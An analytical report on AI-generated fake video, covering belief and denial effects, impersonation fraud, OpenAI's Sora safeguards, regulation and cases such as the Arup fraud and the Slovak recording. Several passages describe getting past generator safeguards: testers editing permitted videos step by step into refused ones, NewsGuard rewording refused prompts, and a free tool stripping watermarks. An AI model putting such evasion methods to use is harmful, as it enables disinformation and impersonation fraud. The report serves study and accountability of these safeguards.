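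General warnings about deepfakes can reduce people's belief in what genuine videos show. Clark and Lewandowsky told some participants only to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". The warning didn't make them more likely to call the video fake, but it lowered their belief in Carter's guilt even when the recording was genuine, from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from -3 to 3. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, another group of participants was told that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Just 21.6 percent selected only the fake, and nearly half selected more than one video.

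Some of this doubt is reasonable. If the ratio in the riot example has fallen from 100 to 5, people should trust an anonymous clip less than they used to. They may end up better informed than before if they turn to a careful broadcaster instead. The doubt does harm when people conclude that nobody can know anything, because they will then miss real emergencies.

### Denial of true recordings

The liar's dividend is the advantage a guilty person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. This can work without any fake video, as long as the audience knows that such fakes exist.

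*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports survey experiments that showed more than 15,000 American adults in total real political scandals, along with possible responses from the politicians involved. Falsely calling a scandal fake could raise support for the politician among voters across the political spectrum. But these denials were less believable when the scandal was shown on video than when it was reported in writing.

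Video therefore still served much of the function that Rini describes when they ran those experiments. Their finding may not last, because it depends on how easy people think video is to fake. In the worked example, a politician who denies a clip is asking voters to use a ratio of 5 instead of 100, which was hard to justify when convincing fakes were rare.

Clark and Lewandowsky's mislabelled videos give a rough idea of what a successful denial could achieve. When a warning wrongly flagged the genuine bribery video as a deepfake, the share of viewers who judged Carter guilty because of the video fell from 89.7 to 65.8 percent. For the influencer, the share fell only from 83.3 to 78.9 percent. However, the warning seemed to come from the platform, and people would presumably be more sceptical of a denial from the accused.

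A politician's supporters are the easiest people to convince with a denial because they already think the scandal is unlikely. Barari and colleagues found that people often mistook authentic videos of a political scandal for deepfakes when the politician was from their own party.

### Impersonation of a trusted person

In an impersonation, the fake video serves as evidence of who is speaking. An employee who recognizes the finance director in a video message believes the director sent it, and pays an invoice because the director has the authority to order it. The request may be ordinary, and an employee who gets such requests every week already expects them, so even weak evidence can be enough to convince them that the message is real.

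In fraud that uses fake video, general persuasive skill matters less than whom the fraudster impersonates. The script can be two sentences long. The video also needs only one viewer, so it may never reach a fact-checker or get enough views to be noticed. Impersonation can also serve political ends, as in the crude clip from March 2022 in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his people to surrender.

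The experiments provide less evidence about this effect than about the others, because participants usually watch strangers. Spearing and colleagues came closest to testing it by varying how they introduced their fake witness. They told some participants that she was a respected local doctor and others that she was a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The doctor's accusation did more damage to the politician, although viewers were no less likely to recognise the video as a deepfake. A warning reduced the doctor's influence by more than the publicity-seeker's. But even with a warning, the publicity-seeker still had about half the effect that the doctor had without one.

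People's reactions to a doctor they have just heard of are weak evidence of how they would react to a parent or a manager. Familiarity might help victims spot a fake, because they know how the person talks. In Spearing and colleagues' first experiment, British participants found the fake witness more credible with an Indian accent than with a British one, perhaps because flaws in a familiar accent are easier to hear. But familiarity might also make people less guarded, and none of these studies tested which effect is stronger.

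An employee who doubts a recorded message can ask a question and see whether they get an answer. That check is weaker in a live call because software can put one person's face on another's in real time, as researchers demonstrated in 2016. Calling the director back on a known number still works, without requiring the employee to judge the video.

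## How companies and laws have classified AI video generators

OpenAI classified fake video twice in ten months, differently each time. When it released its video generator Sora in December 2024, its safety framework still tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports no evidence of significant risk in the other three categories, which were cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. It explains that those risks come from models that work with computer systems, use scientific knowledge or make their own decisions. For persuasion, it identifies potential risks "of impersonation, misinformation, or social engineering".

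All three dangers work by making someone believe that an event happened or that a particular person is speaking, and none depends on good arguments. OpenAI classified fake video under persuasion but published no measurement of how persuasive it was. It gave Sora no level on its 2023 persuasion scale and reported no experiment that asked people what they believed after watching Sora videos.

OpenAI responded with two kinds of safeguards. The first limited the use of real people's likenesses. Filters looked for well-known faces, software rewrote users' requests to remove the names of public figures, and only some users could upload pictures of people. The second was provenance information, which shows where a file came from. OpenAI reasoned that a video's persuasiveness may depend on whether viewers know AI made it.

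Sora's provenance system had three parts, each with a different weakness:

- Every file carried signed metadata in the C2PA format, a record of origin with a digital signature that no longer matches if somebody alters the file. Anyone can get rid of the record by filming the screen or saving a copy without it.
- A visible watermark appeared by default. Artists who tried Sora early found that it got in the way of their work, so OpenAI let paying users download videos without it.
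- OpenAI's investigators had a search tool that compared a suspicious clip with Sora's past output. It could work after the other marks had gone, but only for OpenAI's own staff.

Before Sora's launch, outside testers in nine countries made more than 15,000 videos while trying to get around its safeguards. They found they could edit a permitted video, step by step, into one that Sora would have refused to make from a single request. OpenAI also tested a filter for deceptive election content on about 500 artificial prompts. The filter caught 98.23 percent of the prompts it should have caught, and 88.80 percent of the prompts it flagged were violations.

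### One protest scene with two meanings

OpenAI didn't try to block everything that could mislead. It pointed out that a film-maker may need a protest scene, but that the same scene becomes disinformation if somebody presents it as a current event and adds false claims. OpenAI concluded that preventing every such use was neither practical nor advisable.

This argument is right about footage of an anonymous crowd, where the lie is added later, in a caption on another company's website. It is weaker when the false claim is in the video itself. A clip of a newsreader falsely announcing that a government has banned something can mislead people without a caption. The developer can find the claim in the request and the soundtrack. The developer still has to work out whether the claim is false, which is difficult for news that broke that morning, and whether the user is writing satire, but it has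 far more information than it does with an anonymous crowd.

### Sora 2 and the missing category

OpenAI released Sora 2, which added synchronised sound and greater realism, on 30 September 2025. By then the company had dropped persuasion from its framework, saying the risk didn't meet its criteria, and the remaining categories had little to do with making videos. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) contains no framework assessment and covers fake video under the heading "Misuse of Likeness & Deceptive Content".

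Reclassifying the risk had little visible effect on the product. Sora 2 still had filters, signed metadata, a visible watermark and internal detection tools. Some limits were tighter at launch, when OpenAI blocked videos of real people unless they had agreed through a feature called cameo and didn't let users turn one video into another. The reclassification removed the possibility that a high persuasion score would stop a release, but OpenAI had never published such a score for Sora.

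The new system card still covered persuasion, as a kind of prohibited content. The outside testers' list of prohibited material included misinformation and disinformation in 2024, but "political persuasion" instead in 2025.

The new heading also combines two different harms. Misuse of likeness wrongs the person shown, even if every viewer knows the video is fake. Deceptive content wrongs viewers by misleading them, which a video can do without showing a real person. A rule that requires consent from real people therefore works well against misuse of likeness but does not cover a video of an invented election official tearing up ballots.

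### What the 95.52 percent figure measures

OpenAI reported that its safeguards blocked 95.52 percent of generated videos that broke its rules on political persuasion, a category it calls "violative political persuasion". For this test, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from testers who were trying to produce forbidden material and ran them through a version of Sora 2 built to comply with requests. It graded the results, then had its production safeguards scan the frames, captions and audio transcripts.

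This score understates OpenAI's defences in one respect, because separate filters also check the request before Sora makes anything. It is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI doesn't define the category or give the number of videos in it. "Violative" presumably refers to OpenAI's usage policies, which restrict political campaigning, so an honest advertisement for a candidate might count as a violation while a false news report about a soft drink might not. A protest scene that OpenAI permits isn't a violation either, so letting it through can't lower the score, however somebody later uses it.

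The safeguards also let through 98.67 percent of harmless videos in the same category and wrongly blocked the other 1.33 percent. When violations are rare, even this low error rate means that most blocked videos are harmless. Suppose users make a million political videos and 1,000 of them break the rules. At the reported rates, the safeguards would catch about 955 violations and miss 45, but would also block about 13,300 harmless videos. Only about 1 in 15 blocked videos would be a real violation. A stricter filter would miss fewer fakes but wrongly block many more honest users, which helps explain why a company might accept a score below 100.

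Readers can't tell from this figure whether Sora 2 was safer than its predecessor. OpenAI had reported 98.23 percent for election deception in 2024, but that test used different prompts and a different category, and the 2025 results have no separate row for elections. Neither number measures how convincing the missed videos were.

### NewsGuard's test

Two weeks after the release, analysts at NewsGuard, which tracks false claims online, tried to get Sora 2 to make videos illustrating 20 such claims. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) report in *OpenAI's Sora* that it did so for 16 of them.

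The analysts took the 20 most recent claims from NewsGuard's database, leaving out six about named public officials because OpenAI had promised to block public figures. They typed each claim as a plain statement. If Sora refused, they tried up to two new wordings, for example replacing "ICE agent" with "immigration official". Sora produced videos for 11 claims on the first attempt and for 5 more after rewording.

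Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts, with a presenter reading out the falsehood, so OpenAI's point about the protest scene doesn't apply to them. Others showed the supposed event, such as immigration officers detaining a toddler, and that video looked more realistic than the blurred photograph that had originally accompanied the claim. Sora made videos for all five claims that came from Russian influence operations, including three about election fraud in Moldova. OpenAI had built a filter in 2024 for almost exactly that kind of content.

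Sora refused to make videos of the other four claims, two of which were about medicine. One of the four was that the National Guard had pepper-sprayed left-wing protesters, although Rubinson and Chomnalez had found three Sora clips of police detaining and pepper-spraying protesters that had drawn millions of views. Those clips still had the Sora watermark. The analysts couldn't tell why Sora made some videos and refused others.

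OpenAI's 95.52 percent block rate and NewsGuard's 80 percent success rate measure different things. If the safeguards had blocked 95.52 percent of attempts at NewsGuard's claims, and each of three attempts had an independent chance of getting through, Sora would have produced videos for about 13 percent of the claims, or two or three out of 20. It produced videos for 16. Either most of those claims fell outside what OpenAI counted as forbidden political persuasion, or the safeguards worked much worse on ordinary requests than in OpenAI's test. The first explanation probably accounts for more of the gap, since a claim such as a passenger's removal from a Delta flight has little to do with political campaigning. NewsGuard thought the videos appeared to break OpenAI's separate rule against misleading people.

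The 80 percent figure comes from only 20 claims. Even if they were selected at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent. The test measured whether Sora would make a video, but nobody checked how many viewers would believe it. Lip movements sometimes didn't match the words.

The likeness rules worked better. Sora refused requests that named President Zelensky, and descriptions meant to produce Donald Trump and Elon Musk also failed. On 10 October, a request for "Ukraine's wartime chief" produced a man resembling Zelensky, but the same approach failed on several accounts a few days later. A free online tool removed the visible watermark in about four minutes, leaving a slight blur. When Rubinson and Chomnalez asked about this, OpenAI's spokesman described the company's watermarks, metadata and search tools but did not address how easily people could remove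 the mark.

### What happened to Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the product used a great deal of computing power while every leading AI company was short of it, and that the research team would move to simulating the physical world for robotics. The app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the service that let other companies build on the model.

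Sora may return under a different owner. In October, The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating with a new company that makes AI video for film-makers. Its founders are the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa and Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora. *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a summary of that report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, adds that the two sides hadn't settled whether the company would receive Sora's weights.

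If it did, customers would learn little about the new product from OpenAI's test results. The filters, the watermark and the search tool are separate from the model, so the new owner would have to license them or build its own. It would also be selling to professionals, who have good reasons to want realistic crowds and no visible watermark.

### Google, xAI and ByteDance

Google kept harmful manipulation in its safety framework, so its video models are a useful comparison. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk. The company's model card for a more recent general-purpose model, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, has a section headed "Frontier Safety Assessment".

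Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the card published with the company's new video model in May, has no such section. It covers fake video under prohibited uses, which include "misinformation, misrepresentation, or misleading activities". Google DeepMind reports that specialist teams tried to break the safeguards and that it reviewed the model's safety before release, but it doesn't give results. Google may have assessed the model for manipulation without saying so, but its manipulation threshold concerns interactions with a model, so it would not fit a video generator well.

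| Model | Where the company placed fake video | Framework result reported | Marks on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, December 2024 | Persuasion, within the safety framework | Risk named, no level given | Signed metadata; visible watermark by default |
| Sora 2, September 2025 | Misuse of likeness and deceptive content | None | Signed metadata; visible moving watermark |
| Gemini Omni Flash, May 2026 | Misinformation and misleading activities, within usage policy | None | SynthID invisible watermark |

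At launch, Google DeepMind restricted Gemini Omni Flash's ability to change what people say in an existing video while it studied how to offer this responsibly. The ability would be very useful to someone impersonating a finance director or a president. A company can evidently withhold a dangerous capability without a framework threshold, but outsiders then have no stated test for judging its decision to release that capability.

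In November, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a new version of the product that makes 15-second clips, keeps details more consistent and costs 30 percent less. Fact-checkers look for inconsistent details, such as the phone that vanished from a protester's hand in the Gosport clip.

xAI, which makes the Grok Imagine generator, had left persuasion out of its 2025 safety framework. Fake video therefore came under the company's usage policy, which bans pornographic depictions of real people. In January 2026, that rule failed badly. Users had Grok undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs posted on X, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. xAI then restricted edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Its hardest test so far concerned likeness, and nobody needed to be deceived for the harm to occur.

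The Chinese company ByteDance faced a similar dispute in February 2026, when its Seedance 2.0 model produced convincing clips of film stars and Disney characters. Studios threatened legal action, and ByteDance promised stronger protection for likenesses and intellectual property. In China, disinformation is mainly a matter for the state. Since September 2025, national rules have required both a visible label and hidden metadata on AI-generated video. Social media platforms must check for the metadata and warn viewers about suspected AI content, and no one may maliciously remove or forge a label.

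### The European definition of a deep fake

The EU's AI Act classifies a fake video by what it looks like. It defines a "deep fake" as AI-generated or AI-altered image, sound or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic to a person. The definition doesn't require that anyone intend to mislead or that the content change anyone's mind.

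The Gosport clip seems to meet the legal definition of a deep fake, because Gosport exists and a casual viewer would think the footage was real. A clip of a crowd in an unidentifiable street is a less certain case, since it may not resemble any existing place or event until somebody adds a caption. The caption, which belongs to the part of the deception that OpenAI says lies outside the file, can therefore determine whether the file is legally a deep fake.

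The Act imposes two duties. The company that provides a generator must mark its output in a form that machines can detect, whether or not the video is deceptive. A "deployer" (a person or organisation that uses the system) must disclose that a deep fake is artificial. For obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work, a notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough. For a large company, breaching either duty carries the same maximum fine as breaching the rules for general-purpose models.

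The disclosure duty has a large gap because the Act doesn't treat people who use AI for a personal, non-professional activity as deployers. A political consultant who makes a fake video of a riot has to label it, but a hoaxer who makes one for fun probably doesn't. The duty also doesn't seem to apply to someone who crops the label off another person's clip and posts it as news, because they haven't used the AI system. China's ban on removing labels is aimed at people who do this.

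The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market a few more months to add the machine-readable marks. It also organised a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling. Under the code's first draft, from December 2025, providers would combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, because no single method survives every kind of copying. Deployers would use a common icon so that viewers learn to recognise it.

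An investigator can use a mark to identify a clip as artificial only if the tool's maker complied. An unmarked clip may be genuine, may have lost its mark, or may come from a free model whose user switched marking off. If viewers start to treat a missing icon as a sign that a clip is genuine, unmarked fakes could become more convincing.

### Whether a video generator can pose a "systemic risk"

The AI Act could also require companies to assess a video generator for harmful manipulation, but only if the generator is a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

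The first is quite easy. A general-purpose model must be able to do a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can either produce language or turn text into images or video. On this view, a video generator can qualify despite having only one kind of output, because it can show a wide range of things.

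The second condition is much harder to meet. The Act presumes systemic risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, 100 times the first figure. Below that line, the Commission can still designate a model based on factors such as its types of input and output and its number of users. But the underlying legal test is whether the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A system that only makes videos would struggle to match a leading chatbot on most tasks, even if its fake videos were very convincing.

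Newer designs may blur this distinction. Google DeepMind describes Gemini Omni Flash as combining "Gemini's intelligence" with its media models. If a company builds a video generator by training a large language model further, the computing power used to train the original model would probably count towards the generator's total. The generator could then exceed the threshold for reasons that have little to do with how realistic its videos are.

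### American law on elections and intimate images

The United States has no general federal law against election deepfakes. More than two dozen states have passed their own laws, which usually cover fake depictions of candidates in the weeks or months before a vote. Some ban the material, and others require a label.

Courts have been sceptical of the broader laws. In 2024, California banned the knowing distribution of materially deceptive content about candidates near an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. The law allowed labelled parody, but required letters so large that the label would have filled his screen. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025 as a violation of free speech. American courts protect even false political speech in most circumstances,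 and they expect a state to try milder remedies first, such as letting others answer the falsehood.

Mendez also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content. He relied on Section 230, a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The two rulings leave California with little power over people who post election fakes or the sites that carry them.

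Minnesota's law has lasted longer. Kohls and a state legislator challenged it, but in 2025 a federal appeals court refused to suspend it. The judges found that the law didn't cover Kohls's labelled parody and that the legislator had waited too long to ask for urgent relief. They did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. The ban covers "digital forgeries" that a reasonable person couldn't tell from an authentic picture. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

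The constitutional case for this law is stronger because the harm doesn't depend on persuading voters. The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota had already upheld state laws against sharing real intimate pictures without consent, largely on privacy grounds. A fake image reveals no private fact, so those rulings don't settle the matter, but it humiliates an identifiable person in much the same way. The removal rule is more open to challenge, since a platform with 48 hours to act may delete lawful material to be safe.

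A fake protest video usually falls outside both groups of laws, because it shows no candidate and no intimate image. California's AI Transparency Act could still apply to the company whose tool made it. The act requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to embed hidden information about the origin of their images, video and sound, and to offer a free tool for reading it. A 2025 amendment moved the act's starting date to 2 August 2026, the date the EU's AI Act had set for its own marking requirement. The California requirements apply whether a clip is persuasive, deceptive or harmless, so the developer can comply without knowing how anyone will use it.

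## Whether fake video belongs under persuasion or disinformation risk

A labelling law can apply to every AI-generated clip, regardless of how it affects people. A company writing a capability threshold has to be more specific, because it needs to know which ability to test. Existing definitions of dangerous persuasion conflict on whether fake video counts.

Suppose one person posts a single fake clip of a protest, as in Gosport, another spreads many such clips across a country before an election, and a third shows an employee a fake video of their boss.

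| Definition | One posted hoax | A coordinated campaign | A fraud on one employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's threshold | No | No | Not if the video is a recording |
| European Commission | Probably too small | Yes | Only if the employee is a "high-stakes decision-maker" |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Probably not | Yes | No |

OpenAI's 2023 text covers "static" content and social engineering, so all three uses fall within it. However, no level on its scale suits a fake recording.

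Google's threshold concerns interactions with the model, and someone who watches a posted clip has not interacted with the model that made it. But Google describes the wider risk as people misusing highly manipulative models in ways that could cause large-scale harm. A video generator might fit that description, so it is unclear whether Google meant to exclude video.

The European definition concerns risks from "enabling" the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, and it lists deception as one of the means. The model therefore doesn't have to deceive anyone itself, because a hoaxer can use it to carry out a planned deception. People applying the Code seem to read the definition this way. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of companies that signed the Code discussed scenarios involving "widely distributed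 AI-generated content". Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four the Code names, and the European Commission gives false content and non-consensual intimate images as examples. A company could therefore assess fake video as manipulation, as false content, or as both.

Under OpenAI's 2026 definition, whether a fake video belongs under persuasion or disinformation risk depends on whether someone uses it in an influence operation, which a tester who examines the video before release can't know.

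### Fake video as persuasion

The case for treating fake video as persuasion has three premises:

1. Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what people believe or do.
2. A realistic fake video can change what people believe, and sometimes what they do.
3. A company should test any ability that changes beliefs under the heading of persuasion.

OpenAI listed impersonation and misinformation as persuasion risks when it released Sora in 2024. The European Partnership for Democracy comes close to this position, since it wants the Code's entry on manipulation to name deepfake messages that discourage people from voting.

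The second premise has good support. Most people who saw an unlabelled fake confession in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments judged the person guilty. The third premise is weaker. A forged bank statement also changes beliefs, but that is not a reason to test the printer for persuasiveness. Most persuasion tests measure how well a model argues, so a video generator could do badly on them and still make fakes that fool nearly everyone.

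Someone who places fake video under persuasion can fairly answer that one category may contain several kinds of test, as persuasion did in OpenAI's 2023 plans. But they would then be accepting that video needs its own test, so the remaining disagreement would be mostly about which heading to put it under.

### Fake video as disinformation

On another view, fake video is a problem of use and distribution:

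1. The same clip can be a film scene or a hoax, depending on who posts it and what they write.
2. The harm therefore comes from how people use and spread the clip.
3. Safety frameworks deal with what models can do, so fake video belongs outside them.

OpenAI made the first point about protest scenes in 2024. In 2026, it used similar reasoning to favor monitoring influence operations after release. Neither document draws the full conclusion, so the full argument is a reconstruction.

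The first two premises are also true of biology. The same laboratory advice can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, and the harm depends on what that person does next. Companies set thresholds for biology anyway, because a model might remove an obstacle that stops most attackers. The need for professional production used to be an obstacle to faking video, but that work now takes minutes, according to Timothy Graham, a digital media expert quoted by the BBC Verify journalist Copeland.

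Defenders of the disinformation view can reply that this obstacle never mattered much, because a hoaxer can put a false caption on old footage. Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026) examined a video that mixed fake clips with footage from Lebanon and Gaza. If real footage from Gaza can pass for footage of Iran, a video generator adds little to what a hoaxer can already do.

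The reply works only for events that resemble something already filmed. A video generator can also produce footage that no archive contains, such as an Iranian missile setting an American aircraft carrier on fire or an innocent politician confessing to a bribe.

### Fake video as a threat to evidence and identity

A third argument treats fake video as a risk of its own:

1. People use recordings to check what others tell them, and they use faces and voices to recognise who is speaking.
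2. Cheap, realistic fakes make both checks less reliable, even for people who never believe a fake.
3. Tests of opinion change don't measure this loss, and rules against misleading posts don't prevent it.
4. Companies should therefore assess it separately.

Rini and Fallis defend versions of the first two premises, but neither was writing about safety frameworks. The other two premises are a reconstruction. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Alimardani and Rigot (2026) describe the loss in wartime. They borrow the term "ambient uncertainty" from shirin anlen of the human rights group WITNESS, and argue that this uncertainty lets every side dismiss documented evidence as fake.

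De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, reject the idea that recordings were objective before AI. They argue that recordings have always become evidence through a social process, usually on terms that favour the powerful. But they also discuss the bystander video of George Floyd's murder, without which the official account of a medical incident might have stood. That account would have been easier to defend if viewers had thought the teenager who filmed the video could have generated it on her phone.

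The loss comes from all generators together, so withholding one model would barely reduce it, and no company can work out its own share. This is a good objection to a release threshold, but a company could still treat the risk separately by marking its output, requiring consent for likenesses and helping people who check footage. The objection also doesn't apply to impersonation, where investigators can trace one person's loss to one video.

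### Fake video as an aid to a persuader

The last position focuses on what a clip cannot do:

1. A clip can't choose its viewer, answer a question or follow up a request for money.
2. The gravest harms need someone who can do these things.
3. AI agents can increasingly do them for thousands of people at once.
4. A company should therefore test a video generator together with a persuasive agent.

This is also a reconstruction, though parts of the Code support it. The European Commission asks companies to consider what other software a model may be integrated into, and lists interactions with other AI models as a possible source of risk.

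The large experiments on chatbots used typed conversation, so it is unclear how much more persuasive a chatbot would be if it showed the user a fake recording. The recording might help a lot, because supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy in those experiments, and a user can't easily check a recording. But if the fake looked wrong, the chatbot might lose the user's trust for the rest of the conversation.

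Some fake videos cause harm even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. A fake nude video of a pupil humiliates her even if the people who share it say nothing. Someone who classifies fake video as a persuasion risk could limit the argument to harms large enough for a safety framework, but other rules would then have to cover the pupil's case.

### The Arup fraud

In January 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the British engineering firm Arup received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee joined a video conference, and Kong reported in *‘Everyone looked real’* that everybody else on it was fake. According to Fortune (2024), the employee put aside some initial suspicions and made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million). The employee discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

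The Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake* (2024) reports that the police believed the fraudsters had made the conference in advance from public videos and recordings of the officer's voice. There was no real interaction during the call, so on this account the AI did not persuade anyone in conversation, although the case looks that way. The fraudsters ended the call on a pretext and sent further instructions through a messaging app.

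Treating fake video as a threat to identity explains the case best, because the video was used to make the request appear to come from someone with the authority to make it. Google's threshold wouldn't cover the case, since the employee never interacted with a model. Treating the video as an aid to persuasion also explains much of it, because people did the persuading by email and message before and after the call, and an AI agent could have done that instead.

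Hong Kong Government figures allow a rough comparison between fake videos with and without a persuader behind them. Between November 2023 and May 2024, the police recorded 21 online clips that impersonated officials or celebrities, and they knew of nobody who had lost money as a direct result. But in May 2024, another fake finance chief held a video conference of nearly 30 minutes with an employee of a trading company, which lost almost HK$4 million. The numbers are small, platforms had removed the clips, and some victims may not have come forward, but the cases suggest that a fake video does more damage as part of a longer scam than on its own.

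Arup's loss is known precisely, which is rare for harm from fake video. It was about one-fortieth of the 1 billion dollar threshold for a single incident in OpenAI's 2026 framework.

### The Slovak recording

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake audio recording appeared on Telegram in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss election fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. The news agency AFP quickly identified it as a fake, but CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia* reports that the recording reached more than 100,000 people. Robert Fico's party, Smer, won the election.

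The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* describes unnatural pauses in the recording, which Tódová thought was "half-baked". But friends told her that their college-educated colleagues had believed it. Slovak law restricts election coverage just before a vote, which made it harder for journalists to respond. Well-known political figures also shared the recording.

De Nadal and Jančárik doubt some commentators' claim that this was the first election swung by deepfakes. They note that Šimečka may have led the exit polls because Fico's supporters were reluctant to talk to pollsters. Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half already believed false stories about election manipulation. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording played a key role in mobilising disenchanted voters, but calls its own analysis speculative.

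Smer finished about 148,000 votes ahead of Progressive Slovakia. The recording could account for that lead only if it made about 74,000 people switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, which is hard to believe because that is nearly three-quarters of the 100,000 people it is known to have reached. A smaller effect could still have mattered, because a nationalist party that Fico needed for his majority cleared the 5 percent threshold for seats by fewer than 20,000 votes. The recording's true reach is also uncertain because people forward messages privately on Telegram, so its effect on the result remains unknown.

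This case fits best under disinformation. The timing, the legal silence and the politicians who shared the recording probably mattered more than its quality, and testing the voice generator would not have revealed any of these factors.

### Fake footage of the Iran war

The war that began on 28 February 2026 produced fakes on a much larger scale. In *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, Thompson (2026) counted more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos in about two weeks, including some of explosions that never happened. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* quotes a BBC journalist who thought, less than a week into the war, that the conflict might already have set a record for viral AI fakes. In September, Lead Stories was still debunking a clip of a burning American carrier, which had been circulating online since at least March.

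Most of this fits the disinformation view. *Old videos and AI fakes cloud Middle East conflict* (Summers, 2026) found old and unrelated footage circulating alongside the AI material, with much the same effect. *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war* (Ward, 2026) reports that some posts supported state narratives, while others came from individuals who wanted clicks and advertising revenue. Platforms might achieve more by no longer paying for such posts than developers would by testing their models.

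Alimardani and Rigot describe the opposite problem, in which people dismiss real images as fake. American strikes hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab on the first day of the war, and the authorities reported around 170 deaths, most of them schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed it was authentic. PolitiFact found a similar false accusation against a photograph of a crowd in Tehran. Both cases involve still images, but the same denial works against video. Only the evidence view deals with this problem properly, because it can arise without anyone making a fake.

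BBC Verify found that the fakes had drawn hundreds of millions of views, but their effect on what people believed or did is unknown. Alimardani and Rigot's account suggests how such fakes could contribute to deaths. During the attacks of June 2025, AI-generated emergency alerts circulated in Iran alongside official ones, and some Iranians didn't believe the strikes were killing civilians. Alimardani and Rigot trace much of that disbelief to decades of lies by the Iranian state, so AI may have worsened an existing danger.

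### Campaign advertisements and sexual images

AI-generated campaign ads for the 2026 American midterms began appearing more than a year before the vote. In October 2025, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer saying "every day gets better for us" about a government shutdown. Schumer had said those words to a reporter, but the footage was AI-generated and carried a small label. The next month Mike Collins, a Republican seeking to challenge Senator Jon Ossoff in Georgia, released a video in which a fake Ossoff says he has only seen a farm on Instagram, which the real Ossoff had not said.

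The persuasion view fits the Schumer advertisement well because the quotation was real and the committee used a fake performance to make it more damaging. The Ossoff video is either ridicule or disinformation, depending on whether the viewer knows it's fake. The effect of either advertisement on votes is unknown, though Barari and colleagues' results with older deepfakes suggest it was modest.

Sexual deepfakes don't fit any of the four positions well. Fake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread widely in early 2024. The Hong Kong Government's *Regulation of productions involving artificial intelligence technologies* records that later that year, legislators in Hong Kong and Macao reportedly received pornographic pictures showing their faces from fraudsters trying to blackmail them. A blackmailer's target knows the picture is fake but may pay anyway, because other people might believe it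 or because it is humiliating.

The evidence and identity view comes closest, but only if "identity" includes control over one's own likeness. The main wrong here is sexual abuse or extortion, which doesn't depend on what viewers believe. Others have also separated this harm from influence on the public. OpenAI's Sora card covered nudity and deceptive content under different headings. An international expert report on AI safety lists criminal activity separately from "influence and manipulation", according to a summary by the research institute IISD. The harm to each victim is clear, but many never report what happened, so the number of victims is uncertain.

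### What a threshold for video could measure

Realism is the easiest quality to test. A company could show people fake and genuine recordings, and set the threshold at the point where people judge both to be real equally often. But the free model LTX 2.3 came very close to that point in Shykula and colleagues' student test, so a company would learn little about its next model from this threshold. The Slovak recording fooled people despite its flaws, so the threshold would have missed it too.

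For fraud, a company could measure how little material a model needs to imitate a particular person. The company would imitate consenting volunteers from one photograph and ten seconds of speech, and their colleagues would judge whether the resulting messages were genuine. It should switch off its filters for famous faces during the test, because they wouldn't protect a finance director. This test resembles the fraud at Arup, but it doesn't measure how well a model can fake footage of crowds or explosions.

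Cost is of limited use as a measure of risk because price cuts matter mainly to people who want many clips. At the rate Liang and colleagues found, a hoaxer needs about 25 attempts to get one very convincing clip. If each attempt cost 1 dollar, that clip would cost about 25 dollars, plus the time needed to choose it, so a further price cut would hardly matter to someone who wants only one. For a gang that wanted 10,000 different clips, cutting the price to one cent per attempt would reduce the bill from about 250,000 dollars to 2,500.

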